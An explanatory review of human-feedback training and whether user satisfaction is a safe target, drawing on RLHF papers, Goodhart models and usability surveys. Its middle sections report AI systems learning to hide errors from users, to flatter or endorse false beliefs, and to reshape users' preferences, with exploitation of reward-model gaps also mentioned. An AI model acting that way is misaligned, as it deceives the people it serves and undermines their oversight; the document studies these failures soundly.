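*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used human preferences to measure the quality of summaries. Developers usually trained summarizers to imitate human-written summaries word by word, an objective that doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing another synonym. They often evaluated the results with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, but critics had found that it agreed poorly with human judgment. Stiennon and colleagues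 instead collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site. After a correction for length, people preferred the larger trained model's summaries to those by the people who wrote the posts about 65 percent of the time. Without the correction, the figure was about five points higher, so some of the apparent gain came from longer summaries.

An earlier team had found that its paid raters liked summaries the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by writing detailed instructions, answering raters' questions in a chat room and tracking agreement. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The stated goal was summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", so the raters stood in for the researchers, who in turn stood in for anyone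 who might read a summary.

Two years later, OpenAI applied the method to general requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT. Preferences now stood for something much broader, whether an answer did what the user intended while being truthful and harmless. This differed from GPT-3's original objective, which was to predict the next word on a web page. Standard language benchmarks were not much help either, because they favour tasks that a program can mark. Such tasks, including classification and question answering, made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

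About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for comparison. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and also preferred those of an InstructGPT version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks where answers should have used only text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Training on approval made the model more accurate as well as better liked, at least when the raters had instructions to care about accuracy.

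### Who judges, and what they can see

Since then, companies have collected several kinds of judgment, which differ in who gives them and in what that person knows at the time.

| Source | Who judges | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparisons | A contractor with written guidelines | A stranger's prompt and several answers | At work, usually before the model's release |
| Thumbs and similar reactions | A user who chooses to respond | Their own conversation and one answer | Usually just after reading |
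| Votes between two answers | A user whom the company asks to choose | Their own prompt and both answers | Usually before acting on either |
| Behaviour, such as continuing the chat | Nobody directly: the company infers a judgment | The user sees one answer | From seconds to days later |

Paid raters have to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted. InstructGPT's raters could not see where an answer would appear or who would read it, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that the raters might interpret a request differently from how the user meant it. The raters agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Most comparisons had only one rater because of cost.

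The guidelines given to raters also affect how the model behaves. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They had also told raters to reward answers that were humble about what the writer could know, and suspected that this was why the model hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

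Users know what they wanted, but they seldom give feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found that about 0.1 percent of the company's chatbot messages received a heart. Most silence probably means little, but a developer can't tell which silent users were satisfied and which were disgusted.

Behaviour is far more plentiful and harder to interpret. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 messages that people sent after a chatbot answered them. About 82 percent expressed no opinion of the answer, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent positive. To find more positive examples, the researchers counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. In web search, however, engineers treat a similar query typed soon after the first as a sign of dissatisfaction. Either interpretation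 can be right, depending on whether the person is curious or still stuck.

Users also object when a chatbot rightly refuses a request. Peng and his co-authors used a language model to find such complaints and corrected 572 labels, in a final set of about 186,000. When they trained a small reward model without this correction, its accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90 percent to 29 percent, so a few hundred labels were enough to make it usually favor the other response. But the correction also lowered the model's accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless question, from 97 percent to 72 percent.

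A rater may therefore prefer an answer that wouldn't satisfy the user, or reject one that would. A rater comparing the two rice answers isn't hungry, has a guideline about harm and can look up the toxin. The person who asked has a bowl of rice in front of them and normally sees only one answer. They may well be irritated by A and pleased with B. But they may have already eaten the rice and want to know whether to worry, in which case both answers are nearly useless. The user would notice this at once, but the rater would not, because the rater has to pick one.

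Han and colleagues argue that developers should aim to serve the people who use a model, whose priorities may differ from those of paid experts. Their argument is persuasive where raters misunderstand what users want, such as the tone of a letter to a friend, but much weaker where the user lacks a fact that a careful rater would check. Raters with good guidelines come closer to the informed judgment described in the first section, but the company writes the guidelines and so decides what counts as informed.

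### Approval as one reward among several

By 2025, developers were combining users' approval with other rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), when the company chooses reward signals for ChatGPT, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The relative weights shape the finished model, as Facebook's points shaped its feed, but the post does not give them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update whose training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI also looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side votes and usage when it tests a new version on a small group of users, so approval can affect which model it releases as well as what the model learns.

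For mathematics and programming, developers can often train a model without human preferences. A program checks whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests, and returns the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible. A program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with gaps that a policy can exploit. Most open-ended help can't be checked this way, so developers still use preferences as well. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes how the openly documented model OLMo 2 was trained with direct preference optimization and then with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The developers of another open model, Apertus 1.5, put reinforcement learning before preference optimization.

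The rubric, a list of criteria for one question, lies between these two. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) call for 7 to 20 weighted items. For a question about stones in the ureter (the tube from the kidney to the bladder), one essential item is that the answer names a certain type of CT scan as the most sensitive test. Essential items have a weight of 5, and common mistakes have a weight of −1 or −2. An AI grader marks each item, and the program combines the marks into a reward. It is much easier to see what the developers are rewarding from a rubric than from a single preference score, but training then depends heavily on the quality of the grader, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

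Human preferences can also shape the rubrics that AI graders use. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics for long research reports. The model was rewarded partly for producing a rubric that scored the report people had preferred above the one they had rejected. An AI grader could then apply the model's rubrics to reports that no person had compared.

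AI graders can also work from general principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude models use a long statement of values to rank possible responses, and that the company can train later models on the rankings. Dataconomy's *Anthropic overhauls Claude's constitution with new safety ethics principles* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to ask Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". This standard concerns users' interests rather than their approval, but a model ranking draft answers has to predict what will help someone flourish before that person has read the answer or lived with the result. Anthropic also still uses human raters. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to paid crowd workers.

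## What theory says about maximizing satisfaction

Ratings and viewing time usually carry some information about what is good for users. Several researchers have modeled mathematically what happens to that information when a developer maximizes these measures. The models are far too simple to predict how much harm a particular chatbot or feed will do, but they show which assumptions lead to harm and which make satisfaction a reasonably safe target.

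### Goodhart's law

The usual starting point is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the adage's later wording to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. The psychologist Donald Campbell said much the same of school tests, which indicate general achievement under normal teaching but lose that value once teachers aim at the scores.

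An invented example shows how a fair measure can make a poor target. A developer has a fixed amount of effort to spend on a chatbot's answers and divides it between substance, x, and agreeableness, y, so that x² + y² = 1. Users like both:

rating = 0.8x + 0.6y

Substance also does them good, but agreeableness does them some harm, perhaps because people are less likely to check an answer that flatters them:

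user's interest = x − 0.5y

| | x | y | Rating | User's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All effort on agreeableness | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Highest possible rating | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All effort on substance | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Best for the user | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.12 |

If a developer starts with pure substance and then maximizes the rating, the rating rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and the user's interest falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The answers that serve users best are slightly blunt (a negative y), and they get the lowest rating in the table.

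Now suppose a researcher checks the rating on a large collection of answers in which substance and agreeableness vary independently and by the same amount. The rating correlates with the user's interest at about 0.45, so it looks like a fair measure. In that collection, an answer can have more substance without being less agreeable. But the developer has no effort to spare, so making answers more agreeable means giving them less substance. A correlation between satisfaction and performance, like those reported in survey studies, therefore can't show that satisfaction is safe to maximize.

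The effect of maximizing the rating also depends on where the chatbot starts. If it at first only agreed with people, maximizing the rating would raise the user's interest from −0.5 to 0.5. InstructGPT's raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's, and it also made fewer things up, as one would expect if GPT-3 started well short of the point where the two goals conflict.

### Small errors and freak errors

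The rating in this example has a consistent bias. Scores can also contain errors that vary from one answer to the next. Majka and El-Mhamdi model a score as the true goal plus such an error, and study how the goal changes, on average, as one selects options with higher and higher scores.

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for higher scores keeps improving the goal. For example, if the errors are independent of the goal and have half its variance, about two thirds of each extra point of score is real improvement. Among the very top scorers, the correlation between score and goal shrinks toward zero, but the goal still rises, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

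The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that most are small but a few are enormous. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the enormous errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimization becomes useless and then harmful as the tail gets heavier. The result also depends on how the errors relate to the goal. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with low quality, so selecting for the score drives the goal to its minimum.

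They also cite a proof that the penalty for straying from the starting model, described in the previous section, does not rule this out. When scores have heavy tails, there is always some policy with a very high score, a small penalty and little real value. Nobody can tell from theory how heavy a given reward model's tails are, but training experiments have measured the point at which reward model scores diverge from people's judgments.

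### People who watch more than they want to

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) set aside the advertising revenue that can lead a company to pursue engagement. They assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can see only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps eating them.

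In their model each user has two selves. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, her considered self decides whether to leave. The considered self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it takes the other self's weakness into account. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- v, the value of an item while the considered self still wants more
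- W, the value of whatever else she could do with the time
- q, the chance after each item that the considered self still wants more
- p, the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session she wants and the second covers the part she can't stop. If the benefit would be negative, she stays away and both numbers are zero. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, making the content more moreish has these effects:

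| Moreishness, p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items watched | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Benefit to the user | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees engagement grow steadily until the user abruptly quits, and engagement peaks exactly where she gets nothing out of watching. Suppose the platform had instead left p at zero and made the content rewarding for longer, raising q to 5/6. She would also watch six items, but with a benefit of 12. An A/B test that records only session length would show the same result in both cases.

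Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, it is either more moreish than the most beneficial content or holds the user's considered interest for longer while giving her less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximizing engagement is nearly harmless. For instance, if items hook the impulsive self at most 5 percent of the time, their values all lie between 2.9 and 3.1, and the ideal session averages two items, the user loses at most about 0.6 out of a maximum benefit of roughly 4.

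In this model, satisfaction surveys are part of the remedy. If the benefit users report after a session first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform can also check whether fewer people visit while those who do stay longer. The model supports YouTube's decision to supplement watch time with surveys, and the paper thanks Cristos Goodrow, the YouTube engineer, for feedback. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a survey answer is a noisy report of the user's real benefit, and it might not be, for several reasons.

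### Qualities missing from the score

Users' ratings leave out qualities they don't notice. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who cares about several qualities that compete for limited resources, but gives the system a score that includes only some of them. They prove that if the system settles into a final state, every quality missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could still raise the score by diverting resources from a missing quality.

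Their example is a recommender whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four levels can total at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes only ad revenue and engagement quality in the score. The figures below use invented starting levels and assume that no level can fall below zero.

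| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Community well-being | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Score (first two rows) | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| True value (all four rows) | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

The incomplete score works well for the first half of the process, and a company that tested it then would have good reason to be pleased. Losses can become arbitrarily large only under further conditions. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one quality missing from the score must be able to fall very low.

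One safeguard is to hold every quality the score leaves out at its present level, but that is hard when nobody has a full list of them. Another is to revise the score often. At each stage, the designer rewards the qualities where a little more would do the most good for the resources used, and changes the score when increasing other qualities would do as much good. In the table, that would mean stopping midway. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this brings steady improvement as long as the system wastes nothing and changes things slowly compared with how often the score is revised.

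This gives new importance to Ives and his co-authors' decision to drop data security from their questionnaire because it correlated weakly with the other scales. A manager who only read the score from the shorter questionnaire would have had no reason to neglect security, but a developer maximizing that score on a fixed budget would have had a reason to spend as little on security as possible.

### What raters can't see

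Raters sometimes can't observe a quality they care about. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that raters know what they want and judge sensibly but see only part of what a system has done. RLHF then rewards whatever looks best to the raters, given what they see and what they believe about the rest.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs software while a user reads the log. If an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or suppress it. Suppose, using invented values, that a visible failure is worth −5 to the user and a hidden one −10, because she will run into it later. An empty log could also mean that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an empty log conceals a failure, she values it at −3 and prefers it to an error message, which she values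 at −5. Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, which they call "deceptive inflation".

If she puts the chance above 50 percent, the assistant no longer gains by hiding errors. But a successful installation may normally produce no message, so a distrustful user marks it down, and the assistant learns to fill the log with detail she doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification" and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work. They prove that if training settles on behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse, that behaviour must have at least one of these two faults. The same applies to direct preference optimization.

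The problem disappears if raters can see everything that matters. Developers might also account for what raters believe about the parts they can't see. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training failed every time, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. A developer would have to know those beliefs, which differ from person to person. Chatbot users often have the same limited view as these raters, since they can give a thumbs-up to an answer without seeing the web pages behind it.

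### How training can amplify agreement

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the answer should correct or qualify what they said. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) focuses on cases where the model endorses a false belief revealed in the user's message. The paper starts from the objective described in the previous section, a reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. The ideal solution to this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Whether sycophancy increases therefore depends on how the rewards for agreeing answers compare with those for corrections, among answers the starting model already writes.

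Suppose a model initially endorses a certain false belief 20 percent of the time. For simplicity, assume that all answers endorsing the belief get the same score, and all answers correcting it get a different one.

| | Agreement after light training (β = 0.5) | Agreement after heavy training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement scores 0.5 higher | 40% | 97% |
| Agreement scores 0.5 lower | 8% | 0.2% |

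Optimization reinforces whichever responses the reward model already scores higher, so maximizing approval can make a model more truthful as easily as less truthful. If the starting model always corrects a user's false belief, it produces no agreeing responses for optimization to reinforce.

Scores also vary within each group, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Suppose there are ten equally likely agreeing answers, each compared with the same correction. Nine of them win 60 percent of the time, and the tenth, which would get somebody hurt, wins 1 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answers score slightly lower on average than the correction, because the tenth answer's very low score outweighs the small leads of the other nine. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement, but stronger training would increase it, because the nine popular answers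 still score above the correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

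Raters may favour agreement because it feels kind. *Position* (2026) argues that when preference labels reward affirmation, models come to treat emotional support and endorsement of a person's beliefs as the same thing. Raters may also share the user's mistake, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when users rate answers to their own prompts, as with thumbs ratings, than when somebody else rates them. They propose reducing the reward for answers that endorse a false belief by just enough to keep agreement from rising above its starting level. This requires reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult because people often convey their views indirectly.

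The harm from sycophancy depends partly on what users expect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presents a small theoretical model in which a user who correctly anticipates the AI's bias discounts its agreement, while a user who underestimates the bias takes the agreement as evidence that she was right.

### Systems that change what people want

All these models hold people's underlying preferences fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which works better than nagging her about her diet. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would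 have been horrified.

In another example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. By his original standards the first exposure is worth −100, but it turns him into a believer, and by his new standards each later exposure is worth +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but a short-sighted system will serve clickbait, which pleases people now and reduces their trust later.

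Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a flaw in each. Five of them show the range:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The user at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user at the start | The system resists later changes of mind, including good ones |
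| The version of her that the designer thinks best | The designer has to make a contestable moral choice |
| Every version of her that the system could bring about | The system may have to do nothing at all |

They liken ordinary RLHF to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. In the last row, which is the safe one, the system acts only if every version of the user would prefer the result to inaction. Bob's recommender fails this test, but a reading tutor might pass it, because the child may be glad of the lessons both before and after learning to read.

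### Where approval comes close to being enough

Together, the models suggest that satisfaction is a much better target for some requests than for others. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to make a letter to her sister sound warmer. She can see the whole result and knows better than anyone what it is for, and the exchange is unlikely to change her values. Apart from the risk that heavy training will produce abnormal scores, a developer can safely treat her approval as nearly conclusive evidence that the edit is good.

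If she asks whether a pain in her chest is serious, hardly any of this is true. She may hope to hear that it is nothing, and she can't tell whether the answer left out a warning sign. Her rating a month later, after seeing a doctor, would be far more informative than the one she gives right after reading the reply. A company that uses the same approval signal for both requests will get good letters, but the medical advice may be dangerous.

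### The charge of paternalism

Many people would object to overruling her rating even then. They think users are the best judges of their own good, and that a company that substitutes its own judgment treats adults like children. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this view in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that they have the most at stake. He thought that when society interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

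The economist Robert Sugden has made a related objection to behavioural economists who treat regrettable choices as errors that an inner, rational self would not make. He doubts that psychology gives any reason to believe in such a self. Kleinberg and colleagues are open to this criticism, since they explicitly take the considered self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Someone who enjoys two hours of quiz shows and regrets it the next morning may be wrong to regret it. A company that gets to decide which of that person's preferences is the real one may well choose the one that suits its business.

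The best reply accepts Mill's premise and points out that informed and later judgments also belong to the user. Mill thought it legitimate to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Likewise, a user who gives a thumbs-up to the advice that leftover rice is fine if it smells all right wants a safe meal, and would presumably retract the rating after learning about the toxin. A company that trains on the thumbs-up is also choosing among the user's judgments, in this case the one made before eating the rice. Users sometimes say which of their judgments should take priority, for instance by adding break reminders to their own feeds, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms treat a rise in such requests as a warning.

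This reply has limits. Alice's later judgment can't vindicate the assistant, because the assistant produced that judgment. Informed judgment is usually someone's guess about what a user would think, and the guess can reflect the guesser's own values. The reply is strongest when users can make the judgment themselves, because they set a goal beforehand or can hear the facts and choose again.

Users' authority over their own good also doesn't extend to effects on other people. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a news feed whose readers click on items near their own views, and in which people with extreme views are the most likely to like or share what they read. Giving likes and shares more weight increases engagement but also moves extreme and less accurate items up the ranking for everyone. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing platforms for each like or share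 to reduce their incentive to seek them. Under Mill's argument, a reader's neighbours would have grounds to object to such a feed even if she were entirely happy with it.

Mill held that if a man is about to cross a bridge that is dangerous but not certain to collapse, others should warn him and then let him cross. An assistant could treat Alice the same way when the risk falls on her alone. It could remind her of what she asked for, tell her what she may not know, and order the burger if she still wants it. Its developers would not have to decide what is good for her. But if Alice finds the reminder irritating and rates it badly, training on her ratings alone will remove it.

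## Survey studies: do satisfied users perform better?

Ives and colleagues treated satisfaction as a surrogate for a system's effect on an organization. Testing this requires satisfaction scores and a separate measure of how well the same people or organizations perform. But most of the information systems researchers who tested it measured both by asking users. Usability researchers, who watch people use software, could time them and count their mistakes.

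### Two objections to the score

In *A Theoretical Assessment of the User-Satisfaction Construct in Information Systems Research*, Melone (1990) noted that researchers and companies had relied on satisfaction for nearly two decades without a thorough review of the theory behind it. She argued that satisfaction is very close to what psychologists call an attitude, a tendency to respond favourably or unfavourably to something. Attitudes can also serve purposes other than evaluating a system. For instance, an accountant may complain about new software because everyone else in her office does, or because it replaced a program that only she had mastered. Her low score would be sincere but would be weak evidence about the software.

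Gelderman (1998) reports in *The relation between user satisfaction, usage of information systems and performance* that Melone also doubted that users necessarily have an attitude to a system before a researcher asks about it. If a manager forms her opinion while filling in the questionnaire, it can't have affected her earlier work. Gelderman replied that satisfaction can be a proxy for performance without causing it. A system that gives a manager the information she needs will probably make her both more satisfied and better at her job. This is a good answer, but it works only if managers' goals match their employer's.

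Goodhue (1995), in *Understanding User Evaluations of Information Systems*, thought the evidence that users' evaluations measure success was surprisingly weak, and suggested this was because researchers had used such evaluations to measure many different things. Pearson's questionnaire, for example, covers both the accuracy of reports and the attitude of the computer staff. Accurate reports should help a clerk do her job, but it is much less obvious that polite staff will. There is therefore no reason to expect a single answer to whether "satisfaction" predicts performance.

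Goodhue proposed asking users about task-technology fit, the degree to which a system's features match what users need for their tasks. The proposal depends on two claims: that better fit leads to better performance, and that users can judge fit. A survey of 259 users in nine companies strongly supported the second claim, but testing the first requires separate evidence about how people perform.

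### Asking the same person about both

In 1994 Amy Gatian published a paper whose title asked whether user satisfaction is a valid measure of system effectiveness. According to Gelderman, Gatian surveyed department heads and controllers at universities and colleges that used a financial accounting and accounts payable system. In both groups, satisfaction had a fairly strong positive relation to decision-making performance. Among the controllers, it was also related to efficiency.

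Her measures of decision-making performance and efficiency overlapped with satisfaction. For decision-making performance, she asked users how much they thought the system contributed, which Gelderman considered close to another satisfaction question. She measured efficiency by whether the system processed data correctly and issued reports on time. Pearson had counted accuracy and timeliness as parts of satisfaction, so we would expect efficiency and satisfaction to be related.

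Other researchers had similar problems. Jamshid Etezadi-Amoli and Ali Farhoomand found a strong relation between satisfaction and performance among users in 22 organizations, but they too asked how much the software contributed to users' performance. Magid Igbaria and M. Tan did the same in a survey of 371 employees of a large organization in Singapore. Juhani Iivari and Irja Ervasti instead assessed the effectiveness of whole units in a municipal organization with 21 systems. Their results were somewhat ambiguous but leaned towards a positive relation.

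The questionnaire in Seddon and Kiew (1994), *A Partial Test and Development of the DeLone and McLean Model*, shows how much questions about satisfaction and usefulness can overlap. Seddon and Kiew received 104 usable replies from people trained to use a university's new accounting system (DAS). Because staff had to use the system, hours of use would have meant little, so they replaced "use" in the model with "usefulness". Satisfaction and usefulness correlated at 0.71. But one of the four satisfaction questions is "How effective is DAS?", and one of the six usefulness questions asks whether DAS "enhances my effectiveness in the job". People who give a high rating on the first will probably give one on the second too.

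Seddon and Kiew concluded that their results gave considerable support to DeLone and McLean's model. Users' opinions of the system, its information and its usefulness together explained 72 percent of the variation in satisfaction. However, they did not test the model's links from satisfaction to individual and organizational impact, which are the ones that matter for deciding whether satisfaction is a good proxy. Some of their estimates were also unstable. When they split the sample in half at random, the estimated effect of system quality on satisfaction was 0.44 in one half and 0.10 in the other.

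They could think of no statistical test for whether usefulness causes satisfaction or the reverse, so they argued from examples. A new $30,000 car may be only slightly more useful for getting to work than a reliable $6,000 one, but its owner is likely to be more satisfied with it because of its comfort and status. They therefore expected usefulness, among other things, to raise satisfaction. They recommended satisfaction as the best general measure of success because it reflects so many things, but that breadth makes it less suitable for measuring whether people are getting their work done.

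When one person reports both satisfaction and benefit on the same form, the correlation can be too high for reasons unrelated to the system. People like to be consistent, so someone who has reported being very satisfied is unlikely to add that the system harms their work. Some people also tick high numbers whatever the question. Suppose the true correlation between satisfaction and benefit is 0.2, but 40 percent of the variation in each set of answers comes from the respondent's mood and habits on the day. The measured correlation will be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.52, and more than three quarters of that comes from collecting both answers from the same person on one form.

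Careless answers have the opposite effect, because random errors weaken a correlation. So we can't correct these studies by subtracting a fixed amount from their results.

### Gelderman's survey of managers

Gelderman tried to avoid the overlap by asking managers how well their unit was performing, without asking how much the system had contributed. He used an existing set of questions about unit performance and added two about revenues and profit. To measure satisfaction, he used a version of Doll and Torkzadeh's questionnaire. He sent the survey to 1,024 Dutch managers, information managers and controllers. Of these, 170 sent usable replies, and about 100 of those 170 answered the questions on both satisfaction and performance.

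Satisfaction correlated at 0.44 with the established performance questions, accounting for about 19 percent of the variation, and at 0.33 with the questions on revenues and profit, accounting for about 11 percent. Gelderman suggested that financial results depend mostly on things a manager can't influence, such as the state of the economy.

Gelderman also tested the rival proxy, use, by asking how many hours and how many times a week managers used the system, both directly and through an assistant. None of the four measures correlated significantly with performance. This supported the field's preference for satisfaction, at least for managers' systems. He thought use might still be the best measure for websites and other systems aimed at the general public.

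Gelderman concluded that satisfaction was an adequate proxy for a system's contribution to organizational performance. That seems too strong for the evidence, partly for reasons he gave himself. The managers were still assessing their own units, and a cheerful manager may give high marks to both the unit and the software. Organizations that build good information systems are also likely to be well run in other ways, so some of the correlation probably reflects good management. He also cited work by Yolande Chan and colleagues, who found that satisfaction and a system's strategic impact on the firm formed two separate clusters, which suggests that a system can matter a great deal to a company without especially pleasing its users.

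### Timing people and counting their mistakes

In a usability test, a researcher gives someone a task, such as filing an expense report, and records whether the user finishes, how long she takes and how many errors she makes. The user then rates the software. Because the researcher measures her performance directly, the study doesn't have to rely on her own opinion of it.

Nielsen and Levy (1994), in *Measuring usability*, compared users' preferences with their performance in 57 published studies. In about three quarters of cases, users preferred the design they performed better with. If preference were unrelated to performance and each study compared two designs, one would expect about half. The published papers contained too little statistical detail for a full analysis, so Nielsen and Levy mostly recorded only whether the two measures favoured the same design, which meant a tiny advantage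 counted as much as a large one.

Erik Frøkjær, Morten Hertzum and Kasper Hornbæk challenged this conclusion in 2000. An international standard divides usability into effectiveness (whether people get the task right), efficiency (how much time or effort it takes) and satisfaction. In data from one experiment and a selection of conference papers, Frøkjær and his co-authors found no correlation among the three. They advised researchers to measure all three rather than assume that a good result on one implied a good result on another.

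To get better data, Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, went through 2,090 papers published from 2003 to 2005 and requested the raw data from 386 suitable studies. They obtained 73 usable data sets, on subjects ranging from pointing devices to software for writing privacy rules. Satisfaction correlated at 0.16 with effectiveness and at 0.20 with efficiency. Both correlations are low but reliably above zero, and the relation was positive in more than 80 percent of the studies.

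Even when the correlation is low, the difference in performance can be large enough for users to notice. In the studies that recorded errors and preferences, people made errors about 13 percent of the time with designs they preferred and 18 percent with those they didn't. Preferred designs were also about 20 percent faster. A company that picked the design its users liked best would usually have made a reasonable choice, but sometimes the worse one.

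Hornbæk and Law also looked at six studies in which participants had judged the quality of their own answers or their own accuracy. The average correlation between these judgments and actual accuracy was 0.22, but it ranged from −0.23 to 0.80, and Hornbæk and Law could not rule out that the true average was zero. They also could not rule out an average correlation of zero between how quickly people thought they had worked and how quickly they actually had. Users' opinions about their own speed and accuracy are therefore a poor substitute for measuring them, which is another reason to be wary of the surveys that asked employees how much a system had helped them.

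### Why the estimates differ

Two years later, Jeff Sauro and James Lewis reported much higher figures in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009). They collected raw data from 90 usability tests that companies and researchers had run between 1983 and 2008. Most were ordinary product tests with about ten users, the kind companies rarely publish. The table compares their results with Hornbæk and Law's. A positive number means that users who were more satisfied performed better.

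| Satisfaction correlated with | Hornbæk and Law | Sauro and Lewis, rating after the whole test | Sauro and Lewis, rating after each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | – | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Working quickly | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Making few errors | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

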